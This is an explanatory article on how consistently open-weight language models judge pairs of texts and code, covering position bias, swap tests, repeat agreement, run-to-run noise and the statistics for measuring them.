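# How consistently open-weight language models judge text and code

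## What is being measured when a model picks the better of two candidates

Developers and researchers often ask a large language model, called a judge in this role, which of two texts or programs is better. They use its verdicts to rank other models, choose code and train new models. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. In one pair, both solutions generate Fibonacci numbers with the same recursive code, but the first has a single comment and the second has comments explaining nearly every step.

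The prompt shows the sparsely commented snippet as option A and the heavily commented one as option B, and asks for a single letter. If the judge answers A, it seems to prefer sparse comments. But if it answers A again after the snippets are swapped, it has picked the heavily commented version. Together, the two answers give no evidence that the judge prefers either style.

Mokhova and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, pairs of snippets in both orders. Its score for choosing the same snippet both times was 0.00, rounded to two decimal places.

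### Slots, candidates and forced choice

A candidate is one of the texts or programs being compared, regardless of where it appears in the prompt. A slot is a candidate's position in the prompt, first or second, usually labelled A or B. The judge answers with a letter, which identifies a slot, and whoever runs the test converts that letter back into a candidate. The result shows a preference for that candidate only if the judge would have given the other letter with the order reversed. Position bias is a tendency to choose one slot regardless of which candidate is in it. In the extreme case, called position lock, the judge chooses the same slot for all or nearly all pairs.

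The Fibonacci prompt is also a forced choice, meaning the judge must name one candidate and may not declare a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls this the two-option mode, and contrasts it with a three-option mode that adds a letter for a tie. A practical reason to force the choice is that some models pick the neutral answer whenever the prompt offers one. But a judge that finds no difference between two candidates must then still print a letter, and readers can't distinguish that letter from a considered preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran the same comparisons repeatedly on 29 tasks and found that forced-choice verdicts can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality.

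### The kinds of model that serve as judges

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, warn that models behind a company's interface change as the provider updates them, sometimes without notice. A downloaded copy doesn't change, so a second team can run the same test on the same judge a year later.

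General chat models, such as Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, are the most common choice of judge. Their makers trained them to answer all kinds of requests, so researchers can also ask them to judge.

Code-specialised models have seen far more source code in training, which makes them natural candidates for judging programs. Readers of published results have to check whether the researchers ran a base model, which has learned only to continue text, or an instruction-tuned model, which has also been trained to follow requests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the base model LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations. The base model performed competitively on conventional benchmarks, but people often disliked its answers to open questions. The coding models tested by Mokhova and colleagues include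 a base model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Base, and an instruction-tuned one, Qwen3-Coder-30B-Instruct. If the base model does badly when told to reply with only A or B, it may be poor at judging code, or it may not have been trained to follow such an instruction.

The remaining judges are models trained specifically to judge or score. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes the usual training methods as fine-tuning on verdicts written by people or by a stronger model, and reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning which ends in the correct verdict. Prometheus-13B is one such model, and reward models also belong in this group. A scalar reward model gives one candidate at a time a numerical score, while a generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a score or a verdict.

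A newer variety appeared in the autumn of 2026. The typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass and writes no text at all. Most are ordinary language models with a changed output. Perplexity Decider, for instance, is the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B with a decision component where the text output used to be, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) explain in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*

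### Judging two at a time or one at a time

In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two candidates shown in one prompt. In one-at-a-time judging, also called pointwise judging or single-answer grading, it scores each candidate in a separate prompt, and the higher score wins. Because each prompt contains only one candidate, the order of candidates can't bias the score. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their bias tests partly for this reason, since five of the nine biases they tested involve the order of the answers or refer to the answers by label.

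Zheng and colleagues argued for comparing answers in pairs because separate grades may miss subtle differences between them, and because absolute scores probably shift more than relative verdicts when the judge changes. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, add a statistical argument. Models of choice determine the quality of items only up to a change of scale, so a 7 given to one program in isolation need not mean the same as a 7 given to another. They had open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, grade their own solutions from 1 to 10, either singly or two at a time. Selecting solutions by paired grades instead of single grades raised the share of problems solved by up to 10%.

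Comparing every pair of candidates takes many judgments, because n candidates form n(n−1)/2 pairs. With 8 candidates there are 28 pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments.

The practice dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues named it "LLM-as-a-judge" and proposed the best-known remedy for its sensitivity to answer order. They called the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. A month earlier, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had proposed averaging each answer's scores over the two orders.

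### What an unstable verdict does downstream

Leaderboards are the oldest use of pairwise judging. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all rank chat models by a judge's verdicts. Wang and colleagues showed how much the order of the answers alone can change such a ranking. They compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions, using ChatGPT as the judge. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% (66 of 80) when the same answers were shown in the reverse order. An experimenter could therefore have reported either model as the clear winner by choosing the order.

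Upgrading the judge can also change a leaderboard, which is the main complaint in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026). The new judge may be more capable, or it may only have different biases, and readers can't tell which from the change in score alone.

A second use is choosing among several programs that a model has written for the same problem. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this with a knockout tournament over eight candidates, in which several judges vote on each match, each looking at one aspect of the solutions. A knockout needs only seven matches for eight candidates, but one wrong verdict in the first round can eliminate a correct program. If the judge is position-locked and always names slot A, and the tournament keeps the candidates in their original order, the first program on the list wins every time,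 just as if it had been picked without any judging.

A locked judge, which always picks the candidate shown first, does more lasting damage in training, because the next model learns from its verdicts. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports that pairwise judging by a model is now a core component in aligning leading models such as Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model being trained writes a group of outputs for one prompt, and the reward for each output is its average win rate against the rest of the group. If a locked judge compares eight outputs in a fixed order under this scheme, the first wins all seven of its comparisons and earns a reward of 1, while the last wins none and earns 0. Training then reinforces whichever output came first.

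*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains the open-weight Gemma-4 E4B on its own verdicts. To guard against position bias, it has the model judge all 28 pairs of outputs in both orders, which takes 56 judgements per prompt, and counts a pair as a tie if the preferred output changes with the order. A judge that always picks the same position then does no harm, but it also provides no training signal, because every output gets the same reward.

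### Four questions about a judge

"Is this judge consistent?" combines several questions. Does the judge give the same verdict when it sees the identical prompt twice? Does it pick the same candidate when the order changes? Are its preferences transitive, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z? And are its verdicts right? Four imaginary judges show why doing well on one of these questions does not guarantee doing well on the next.

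| Imaginary judge | Repeats itself? | Ignores order? | Verdicts fit together? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | No | Fails half of all swaps | No | Half the time |
| Always names slot A | Yes | No | No preference left to check | Half the time, if the order is balanced |
| Compares each pair on whichever trait differs most | Yes | Yes | Not always | Sometimes |
| Always picks the longer program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when longer happens to be better |

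A judge that decides by coin flip has no preference for either position, but its verdict changes on half the pairs when the order is swapped. Someone who ran only the swap test would mistake this noise for sensitivity to order, so repetition should be measured first. Shi and colleagues therefore treat stability under repetition as a prerequisite for interpreting any measure of position bias.

Some models used as judges show a milder version of always naming slot A. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, several of them open-weight, and measured the effects of both repetition and order for 16. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1, so anyone choosing a judge by repeatability alone would have picked it. It also had the largest position bias. Over pairs shown in both orders, its rate of choosing the first slot was 19 percentage points away from the even split expected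 of a judge that responds only to content.

The order of the candidates affects the newest general models much less than it affected older ones. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the candidates than when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026, including Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two models of the 2024 generation. All eight typed decision models showed a position bias, the worst at 24 in 100, although most of them almost always gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated. The prompts for the general models asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so their result may not hold for prompts that ask for only a letter.

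The third imaginary judge prefers X to Y for its comments, Y to Z for its variable names and Z to X for its brevity. Each verdict stays the same when the order of the two candidates is swapped, but the three verdicts form a cycle. How often this happens is less clear. *Voting with the Graph* treats such cycles as noise in the training signal. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found essentially none across six judges and two collections of school texts. The inconsistencies they did find mostly involved ties, where a judge rated X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but preferred X to Z.

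The last judge picks the longer program. It passes every test of consistency, but it will confidently choose a long program that crashes over a short one that works. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency when the candidates swapped positions from 65.0% to 77.5%. They still kept their original prompt as the default, partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

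In practice, the four properties tend to be correlated. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested, accuracy on one benchmark and the rate of flips under swapping had a correlation of −0.957, so the more accurate judges flipped less. But inferring one property from another can still mislead, in either direction. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, picked the same text in both orders on only 22% of the pairs that Brocai and Becker drew from one collection. Yet the ranking they built from its verdicts matched the teachers' ranking about as well as the one they built from the verdicts of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78%. Gemma's flips were mostly on pairs of nearly equal texts, where a wrong verdict has little effect on a ranking. Such flips would matter more to someone choosing a single program from two close candidates.

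### Pairs with a correct answer and pairs that are a matter of taste

The fourth question makes sense only if a judge's choice can be right or wrong, which is true for some pairs. If one program passes its tests and the other fails, the first is better as a matter of fact, and a judge that picks the second has made a mistake. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) scores 26 judges this way on writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests, and finds that changing the order of the candidates can substantially change a judge's accuracy.

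In the Fibonacci pair, by contrast, both snippets run, and how much to comment depends on the project and the programmer. Mokhova and colleagues chose all four of their traits (commenting, modularity, complexity and readability) so that either option gives working code. They asked 73 experienced programmers to rate their preferences on a scale from 0 to 5, with three programmers rating each pair. Two programmers rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 on commenting. Ratings this far apart could not provide an answer key, and the researchers deliberately did not make one.

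Many benchmarks use human preferences as a proxy for the truth. Performance on these benchmarks is a poor guide to how well a model judges matters of fact. In Norman and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct.

When a judge changes its choice after the two candidates swap order, the meaning of that change depends on the kind of pair. If exactly one of two programs works, the judge must have been wrong in one of the two orders. The change may mean only that the judge has no preference if the choice is a matter of taste, and a forced choice doesn't let it report a tie.

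## Building the pairs, getting a usable answer and measuring run-to-run noise

Since the meaning of a changed verdict depends on the pair, a test of a judge begins with the choice of pairs.

### Choosing the pairs

The simplest design changes one trait and keeps everything else the same, as in the Fibonacci pair from Mokhova and colleagues, where the snippets differ in their comments. If a judge picks the same snippet in both orders, the comments are probably the reason. But comments also make a program longer, so the tester needs to add pairs in which the more heavily commented program is shorter to tell whether a judge favors comments or length.

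Length also distorts results on collections of human preferences. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) drew pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, where people had chosen the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable comparisons. A rule that always picks the longer answer would seem to judge such pairs fairly well, so the researchers kept equal numbers of pairs won by the longer and by the shorter answer. In their first version, they discarded pairs according to the margin of the human vote, which left unanimous votes on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other. A judge that was good at close calls would have seemed to prefer answers of a certain length. In the final version they also matched the groups on votes, which left 130 pairs.

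They recommend scoring a few rules that ignore what the answers say before scoring any model. On the final pairs, always choosing slot A is right 50.0% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer is right 50.8% of the time. An earlier release, since withdrawn, put the correct candidate first in every pair, so a judge that always answered A got a perfect score.

To get pairs with a known correct answer, *CodeJudgeBench* runs many model-written solutions to each programming problem against its unit tests, then pairs one that passes every test with one that fails. It pairs repairs of faulty programs in the same way. In a third task, the judge sees two predicted outputs for the same test input and has to pick the correct one. The three tasks contain 5,352 pairs in total. Paired programs usually differ in length, style and algorithm as well as correctness, so the results show how often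 a judge is right but not which of these differences influenced its choice.

How close the two answers are in quality also matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately used close pairs, whose answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them one at a time. This makes it a stress test, and its noise figures would probably be lower on pairs with an obvious winner.

### Asking for the verdict

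The prompt also has to specify the allowed answers. A tie option or a graded scale ("much better", "slightly better") lets the judge report a weak preference, which a forced choice doesn't record.

The model's probabilities still contain some of the lost information. Before a model prints a letter, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A judge prints A whether it gives A a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Anyone running an open-weight model can read these probabilities directly.

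Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared printed verdicts with verdict probabilities. They showed each pair in both orders and asked for a brief explanation followed by a verdict. Mistral-7B scored 51.5% on MT-Bench by its printed verdicts and 73.5% by its probabilities. Contradictory printed verdicts count as a tie and earn half a point, so a judge that always prints the same letter scores 50%. But such a judge may give that letter a lower probability when it labels the worse text, in which case averaging the probabilities over the two orders favors the better text.

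Some small judges were less accurate when they were not asked for an explanation first. With answers read from the probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.5%, and Prometheus-2-7B's from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below guessing. But when the models gave each text a numerical score instead of naming the better one, scores read from the probabilities were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

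Wang, Zhang and Choi think the explanation commits the model to one line of argument, which makes the verdict nearly certain. So a probability of 0.99 measured after an explanation shows how firmly the verdict follows from that explanation. On another run, the model might write a different explanation and reach the opposite verdict with an equally high probability.

### When the judge gives no usable answer

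A judge model can fail to give a readable verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested a closed GPT model and two small open-weight models on CodeJudgeBench: the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and the general-purpose Qwen3-4B. The prompt required each judge to write its own solution, compare the candidates with it and finish with one of two set phrases. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced a readable verdict 99.2% of the time, but Qwen3-4B did so only 44.4% of the time. In many of the failures, Qwen3-4B kept writing until it reached the maximum length of text it can handle, or started solving the programming problem and never returned to the comparison.

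Zhao and colleagues calculated accuracy from the readable verdicts alone. On code generation, Qwen3-4B was right 71% of the time, averaged over the two orders, but it answered only 49% of the prompts. Counting the missing verdicts as errors would lower its accuracy to about 35%, and replacing them with coin tosses would give about 60%.

The pairs it answered were also easier than the rest. Its reported accuracy with the correct program first was 67.5%, but weighting its results on easy, medium and hard pairs by how many of each the collection contains lowers this to 65.2%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which answered nearly every pair, the same weighting gives the reported 61.0%.

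A cap on answer length causes similar losses. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict may hit the cap mid-sentence, and a badly written parser then extracts a verdict from the fragment. If the parser takes the first capital A as the verdict, an answer that opens with "A careful comparison" counts as a vote for slot A. A default verdict for unreadable answers can also distort the results, because if the default is A, every failure looks like a preference for the first slot. Yang and colleagues have good reason to include parsing failures, and how the software handles them, in their audit of judges.

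Bellibatlu and colleagues capped every judge at 1,024 tokens and reported how often each gave an unreadable answer. On the pairs of chatbot answers, the rate was 11.2% for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-32B.

Requiring a fixed answer format helps produce usable verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) could not parse about 24% of the verdicts from one closed judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made it return the verdict in a fixed data field. With an open-weight model, the tester can go further and allow only the letters A and B. That guarantees an answer even when the model would otherwise have written something else, so it is worth checking the combined probability of the two letters before applying the restriction. If A has a probability of 0.02 and B has 0.01, the model was unlikely to answer with either letter, and the difference between them means little.

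Base models need this check most. Chat models learn during fine-tuning that special markers separate the user's request from the reply. A base model may not have learned this and may respond to a chat prompt with another question or more code. A fairer test is to give it plain text that ends where the verdict should go, preferably after a few solved examples split evenly between A and B, and measure the probabilities it assigns to the two letters. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether their Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was the base or the instruction-tuned version, so its 99% figure is hard to apply to either.

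### Repeat agreement

A judge that always answers may still be answering at random. Language models usually choose each token by a weighted draw, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Running the same prompt twice shows how much the verdict depends on the draw. Repeat agreement is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts match.

Suppose a judge picks candidate X with probability q on each run. Both runs pick X with probability q², and both pick the other candidate with probability (1 − q)², so

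repeat agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

At q = 0.8, the chance that two runs agree is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so a judge that picks X four times out of five gives a different answer on about a third of repeats. The chance of agreement is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.5, and it reaches 0.9 when q is about 0.95.

Over a whole collection, repeat agreement is an average, and very different judges can share the same one. A value of 0.82 results if q is 0.9 on every pair, but also if the judge is certain about 64% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the remaining 36%. Real judges seem closer to the uneven case. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran each comparison 50 times on two OpenAI models and counted the verdicts that went against the majority. The average was about 14% for both models, but the median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, so a few toss-ups supplied most of the noise. (The order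 of the answers varied between runs, so these figures may include some position bias.)

Repeat agreement is the noise floor for every later test. If q is 0.8 and the order of the candidates has no effect, verdicts from the two orders match on only 68% of pairs. Agreement has to fall below 68% to be evidence that the order mattered.

Zhao and colleagues ran their prompts twice at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen3-4B agreed with itself on 84% of the code-generation pairs, 91% of the repair pairs and 71% of the unit-test pairs, presumably counting only pairs with two readable verdicts. The GPT model's rates were similar, at 85%, 93% and 70%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's were 59%, 66% and 50%. The formula allows no value below 50%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B nearly always gave an answer, so its verdicts must have been close to random on almost every unit-test pair.

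### Notes that change the verdict but not the code

The audit's main experiment tested twelve cues. One was the order of the candidates, and the other eleven were notes in the prompt about the two assistants that had supposedly written the programs. One note described assistant A's tone as confident and constructive and B's as hesitant and somewhat negative. The code stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues ran the two Qwen judges with the correct program first and again with it second.

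Their accuracy figures also show how often each judge picked the first slot. If a judge's accuracy is a when the correct program comes first and b when it comes second, it picked the first slot in (a + 1 − b)/2 of all verdicts. The table gives this share for code generation, along with accuracy averaged over the two orders.

| Note about assistant A | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picks first slot | Its accuracy | Qwen3-4B picks first slot | Its accuracy |
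|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 53% | 46% | 71% |
| Confident tone | 92% | 51% | 55% | 72% |
| Refined revision of B's program | 85% | 52% | 56% | 71% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77% | 51% | 50% | 72% |
| Long, detailed response | 29% | 51% | 39% | 69% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was barely better than guessing throughout, and the letter it printed depended largely on the notes. With the note about tone, its accuracy was 93% when the correct program came first and 8% when it came second, so testing only the first order would have greatly overstated its accuracy. The notes shifted Qwen3-4B's answers in the same directions but much less, at least on the pairs it answered.

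The note about tone also raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's repeat agreement from 59% to 86%. This increase may not mean the model's judgments became more reliable, because a judge that picked the first slot 92% of the time without reading the code would have a repeat agreement of 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%.

A model can have good reason to respond to a note. If one program really is a revision of the other, edited for correctness, a careful human reviewer might lean towards the revision too, but a confident tone is a much weaker reason to prefer a program.

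### Why temperature 0 hides the noise

Many testers use greedy decoding, setting the temperature to 0 so that the model always picks the most likely token. If the judge gives its letter immediately, a probability of 0.51 for A then produces an A on every run, and repeat agreement rises to 1. The probability is still only 0.51, though, so a small change elsewhere in the prompt can change the answer. In *JudgeSense*, Llama3-8B rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5 at temperature 0 and gave every summary the same rating on a second run. When the researchers reworded the instruction, only 67% of the ratings stayed the same.

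Other judges vary even at temperature 0. On the same summaries, repeat agreement was 98% for Qwen3-32B, 78% for Qwen3-14B and 73% for Qwen3-8B. Unreadable answers count as disagreements, but they made up less than 1% of each model's total.

One known cause of run-to-run noise is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation in hosted models to server load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. According to course slides from UNC Charlotte, the company sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80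 different answers. With software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers diverged from that word on. Reasoning models produce long outputs in which near-ties are common, so their runs have many chances to diverge.

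Yuan and colleagues varied the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size, always with greedy decoding. On competition mathematics, accuracy across the 12 set-ups had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed the variation on this test. The models were solving problems rather than judging, but a judge that reasons before its verdict could vary in the same way.

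Repeat agreement therefore depends on the whole set-up as well as the model. Qwen3-8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' comparison, but its repeat agreement was only 0.83 on the pairs of chatbot answers in *JudgeSense*, partly because some of its own answers were unreadable. A tester should measure the noise with the prompt, software and hardware that the judge will actually use.

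### Rewording the question and changing the labels

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how rewording an instruction affected 25 judges, many of them open-weight. They gave each judge two versions of an instruction, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", and ran each version twice. They then subtracted the agreement between repeated runs of the same wording from the agreement between the two wordings.

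Changing the wording lowered agreement by an average of 3.4 percentage points when judges chose the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 when they chose the better of two chatbot answers, 5.7 on true-or-false questions and 18.1 on coherence ratings. After allowing for similarity between models from the same company, the researchers could not show that the drops on the first two tasks exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. The drop varied widely between judges. On chatbot answers, Gemma-4-31B's agreement was 99.6% with or without the change, while Llama-4-Scout's fell from 93.8% to 84.6%.

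*The Coin Flip Judge?* found that rewording the prompt had a larger effect on its two OpenAI models. A second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict across 20 runs in 25% of cases, though the test used only ten questions and the answers were closely matched.

The subtraction can make a noisy judge look stable. If a judge picks X with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the expected loss in a two-way choice is (p − q)². A shift from 0.9 to 0.7 produces a loss of only 4 points. Noise pulls both probabilities towards 0.5, which shrinks the loss further. On coherence ratings, the loss from rewording was 33 points for Llama3-8B and only 5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept only 62% of its ratings when the wording changed, while Llama3-8B kept 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's loss was small because it repeated only 67% of its ratings even when the wording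 stayed the same. The researchers draw no conclusions about rewording when repeat agreement is below 90%.

The set of allowed answers also affects the measured instability. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five coherence ratings into "high" and "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, so much of the instability had come from changes between ratings in the same group. Two-way verdicts can similarly hide changes in a judge's confidence. If a judge's probability for A falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it still prints A under greedy decoding.

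Labels can also make consistent judgments look inconsistent. In the withdrawn version of *JudgeSense*, one prompt reversed the question, so that NO meant the statement was accurate. The researchers realised the test was faulty because every judge seemed to contradict itself at nearly the same rate.

In pairwise tests, the letter A normally goes with the first slot, so swapping the candidates can't show whether a judge favours the slot or the letter. The tester can separate the two by labelling the first candidate B and the second A. A judge that favours the letter A will then pick the second candidate, while one that favours the first slot will answer B. The two wordings in *JudgeSense* always use the same answer labels, so its figures for rewording do not include this effect.

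## Showing each pair in both orders

The swap test takes two calls per pair. In the first, the tester puts candidate X in slot A and candidate Y in slot B, and records the letter the judge prints. In the second, the tester swaps X and Y and keeps the question, labels and settings the same. The second call needs a fresh conversation, because the judge may repeat its earlier verdict if that verdict is in the conversation. The tester then matches each letter to the candidate in that slot and checks whether the judge picked the same candidate both times.

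Under forced choice, four combinations of letters are possible:

| Letter when X is first | Letter when Y is first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | X both times |
| B | A | Y both times |
| A | A | First slot twice |
| B | B | Second slot twice |

If the judge prints the same letter twice, its verdict has flipped from one candidate to the other.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the judge sees N pairs in both orders. It picks the same candidate both times on C pairs, the candidate in the first slot both times on P, and the candidate in the second slot both times on R. Swap consistency is C/N, the primacy rate is P/N and the recency rate is R/N. Under forced choice, these three rates add up to 1. The share of inconsistent pairs that favour the first slot is P/(P + R).

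Some testers report only how often the first slot wins, counting every call separately. A consistent pair always adds one win for each slot, whichever candidate the judge prefers, so

first-slot share of calls = (C + 2P)/2N = 1/2 + (P − R)/2N

This share depends only on the difference between P and R, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. Take two imaginary judges, each tested on 100 pairs. The leaning judge is consistent on 46 pairs, picks the first slot in both orders on 40, and picks the second slot in both orders on 14. The even judge is also consistent on 46 pairs, but it picks the first slot in both orders on 27 and the second slot in both orders on the other 27.

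| Measure | Formula | Leaning judge | Even judge | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap consistency | C/N | 46% | 46% | Position consistency |
| Flip rate | (P + R)/N | 54% | 54% | Swap-flip rate, swap error, intra-pair instability |
| Primacy rate | P/N | 40% | 27% | First-slot lock |
| Recency rate | R/N | 14% | 27% | Second-slot lock |
| First-slot share of inconsistent pairs | P/(P + R) | 74% | 50% | Inconsistent-pair primacy |
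| First-slot share of calls | 1/2 + (P − R)/2N | 63% | 50% | |
| Preference fairness | (R − P)/N | −0.26 | 0 | |

The even judge's first-slot share is exactly 50%, which looks like a clean result, yet it flips as often as the leaning judge.

The table gives a simpler form of preference fairness, a score that comes from Shi and colleagues. They multiply R by its share of the inconsistent pairs, subtract the same product for P, and rescale the result to run from −1 (always the first slot) to 1 (always the second). Before rescaling, this is R²/(P + R) − P²/(P + R), which equals R − P. Without ties, the score therefore contains the same information as the share of calls that pick the first slot, and a "fair" score of 0 is possible with any number of flips.

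### When the judge may declare a tie

Allowing ties raises the number of combinations of verdicts across the two orders from four to nine. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, group them into four outcomes: the same candidate wins twice, the judge calls a tie twice, the same slot wins twice, or the judge calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other.

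In this study, judges compared summaries of news articles. With the article at the top of the prompt, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5-mini picked the same summary in both orders on 48.2% of pairs and declared a tie in both on 12.6%. It picked the same position in both orders, and so a different summary each time, on 12.8%, and declared a tie in only one order on 26.4%. Its swap consistency is 48.2% if ties in both orders don't count as consistent and 60.8% if they do, so a published figure means little unless the rule for counting ties is given.

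Without the tie option, GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict on 27.1% of the same pairs. Allowing ties more than halved these reversals, but the total share of changed verdicts rose to 39.2%. Changing from a win to a tie is a milder inconsistency than changing from one winner to the other, and a single flip rate does not distinguish the two. Swap error and intra-pair instability (a term from the SAGE benchmark) count both kinds of change.

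Ties can also inflate consistency. If repeated ties count as consistent, a judge that declares every pair a tie scores 100% without ever picking a winner.

### Testing 40 against 14

Luck is a poor explanation for the leaning judge's 40–14 split. If its flips were equally likely to favour either slot, the number favouring the first slot would behave like the number of heads in 54 tosses of a fair coin. Under that assumption, an exact binomial test gives a probability of about 0.0005 for a split at least as uneven as 40–14, in either direction. For the even judge's 27–27 split, the same test gives a probability of 1.

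The test measures only the direction of the flips, not how many there are, so two judges with the same flip rate can get p-values of 0.0005 and 1. A high p-value doesn't rule out position bias. A judge that always picked the first slot for essays and the second for summaries could produce a 27–27 split on a collection containing both.

Testing all 200 calls as if they were independent coin tosses can hide a bias towards one slot, even though it uses more data. The two calls on a consistent pair always split evenly between the slots, so the total varies less by chance than the test assumes. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, part of the documentation for pairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing pieces of writing, used this test in an earlier version of its analysis. With one prompt, the open-weight model Kimi-K2 was consistent on 88.9% of 190 pairs and named the first slot in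 45.5% of calls. The old test gave a p-value of 0.090, which most readers would take as weak evidence of bias. But those two percentages imply that 19 of the model's 21 flips favoured the second slot and 2 the first, and the exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.0002.

Even that number is probably too small. The 190 pairs came from just 20 writing samples, each used in 19 pairs, so one odd sample could cause many related flips. A tester can avoid the problem by using each text in only one pair, or account for it by resampling whole texts or questions instead of individual pairs.

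With enough data, even a slight preference for one position can be statistically significant. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the first summary in both orders on 38 pairs and the second in both orders on 68, a split with a p-value of about 0.005. But the position effect estimated with the researchers' statistical model was −0.11, which they consider negligible. For the closed model Claude Haiku 4.5, where the same split was 1 to 794, the estimate was −2.35.

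### Coin tosses, locks and repeated prompts

A judge that tosses a fair coin has an expected swap consistency of 50%. A position-locked judge scores 0%. To see what lies between them, suppose the judge picks X with probability a when X comes first and with probability b when X comes second. Its two verdicts match with probability

swap consistency = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1/2 + (2a − 1)(2b − 1)/2

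The result falls below 1/2 only if a and b lie on opposite sides of 1/2, which means the judge's more likely choice changes with the order. Noise alone can't push the expected score below 50%, so a score well below that is evidence of position bias, though a score slightly below it may be chance. On 100 pairs, a judge that picks at random scores between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time.

Both imaginary judges, at 46%, are within that range. The even judge's results are close to the 50, 25 and 25 expected from a fair coin. The leaning judge's results resemble those of a judge that ignores the candidates and names the first slot with probability 0.63 on every call. Such a judge would on average name the same candidate on 47 pairs, the first slot twice on 40 and the second slot twice on 14. So the leaning judge's 46 consistent pairs are not, by themselves, evidence that it read the texts.

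Repeat agreement helps to separate noise from position bias. Averaged over the two orders, it exceeds swap consistency by

repeat agreement − swap consistency = (a − b)²

Without position bias, a equals b and the two measures are equal in expectation. If the even judge's repeat agreement is about 50%, its flips are mostly noise. If it is 95%, the order changes nearly half of its verdicts, in one direction on some pairs and the other on the rest.

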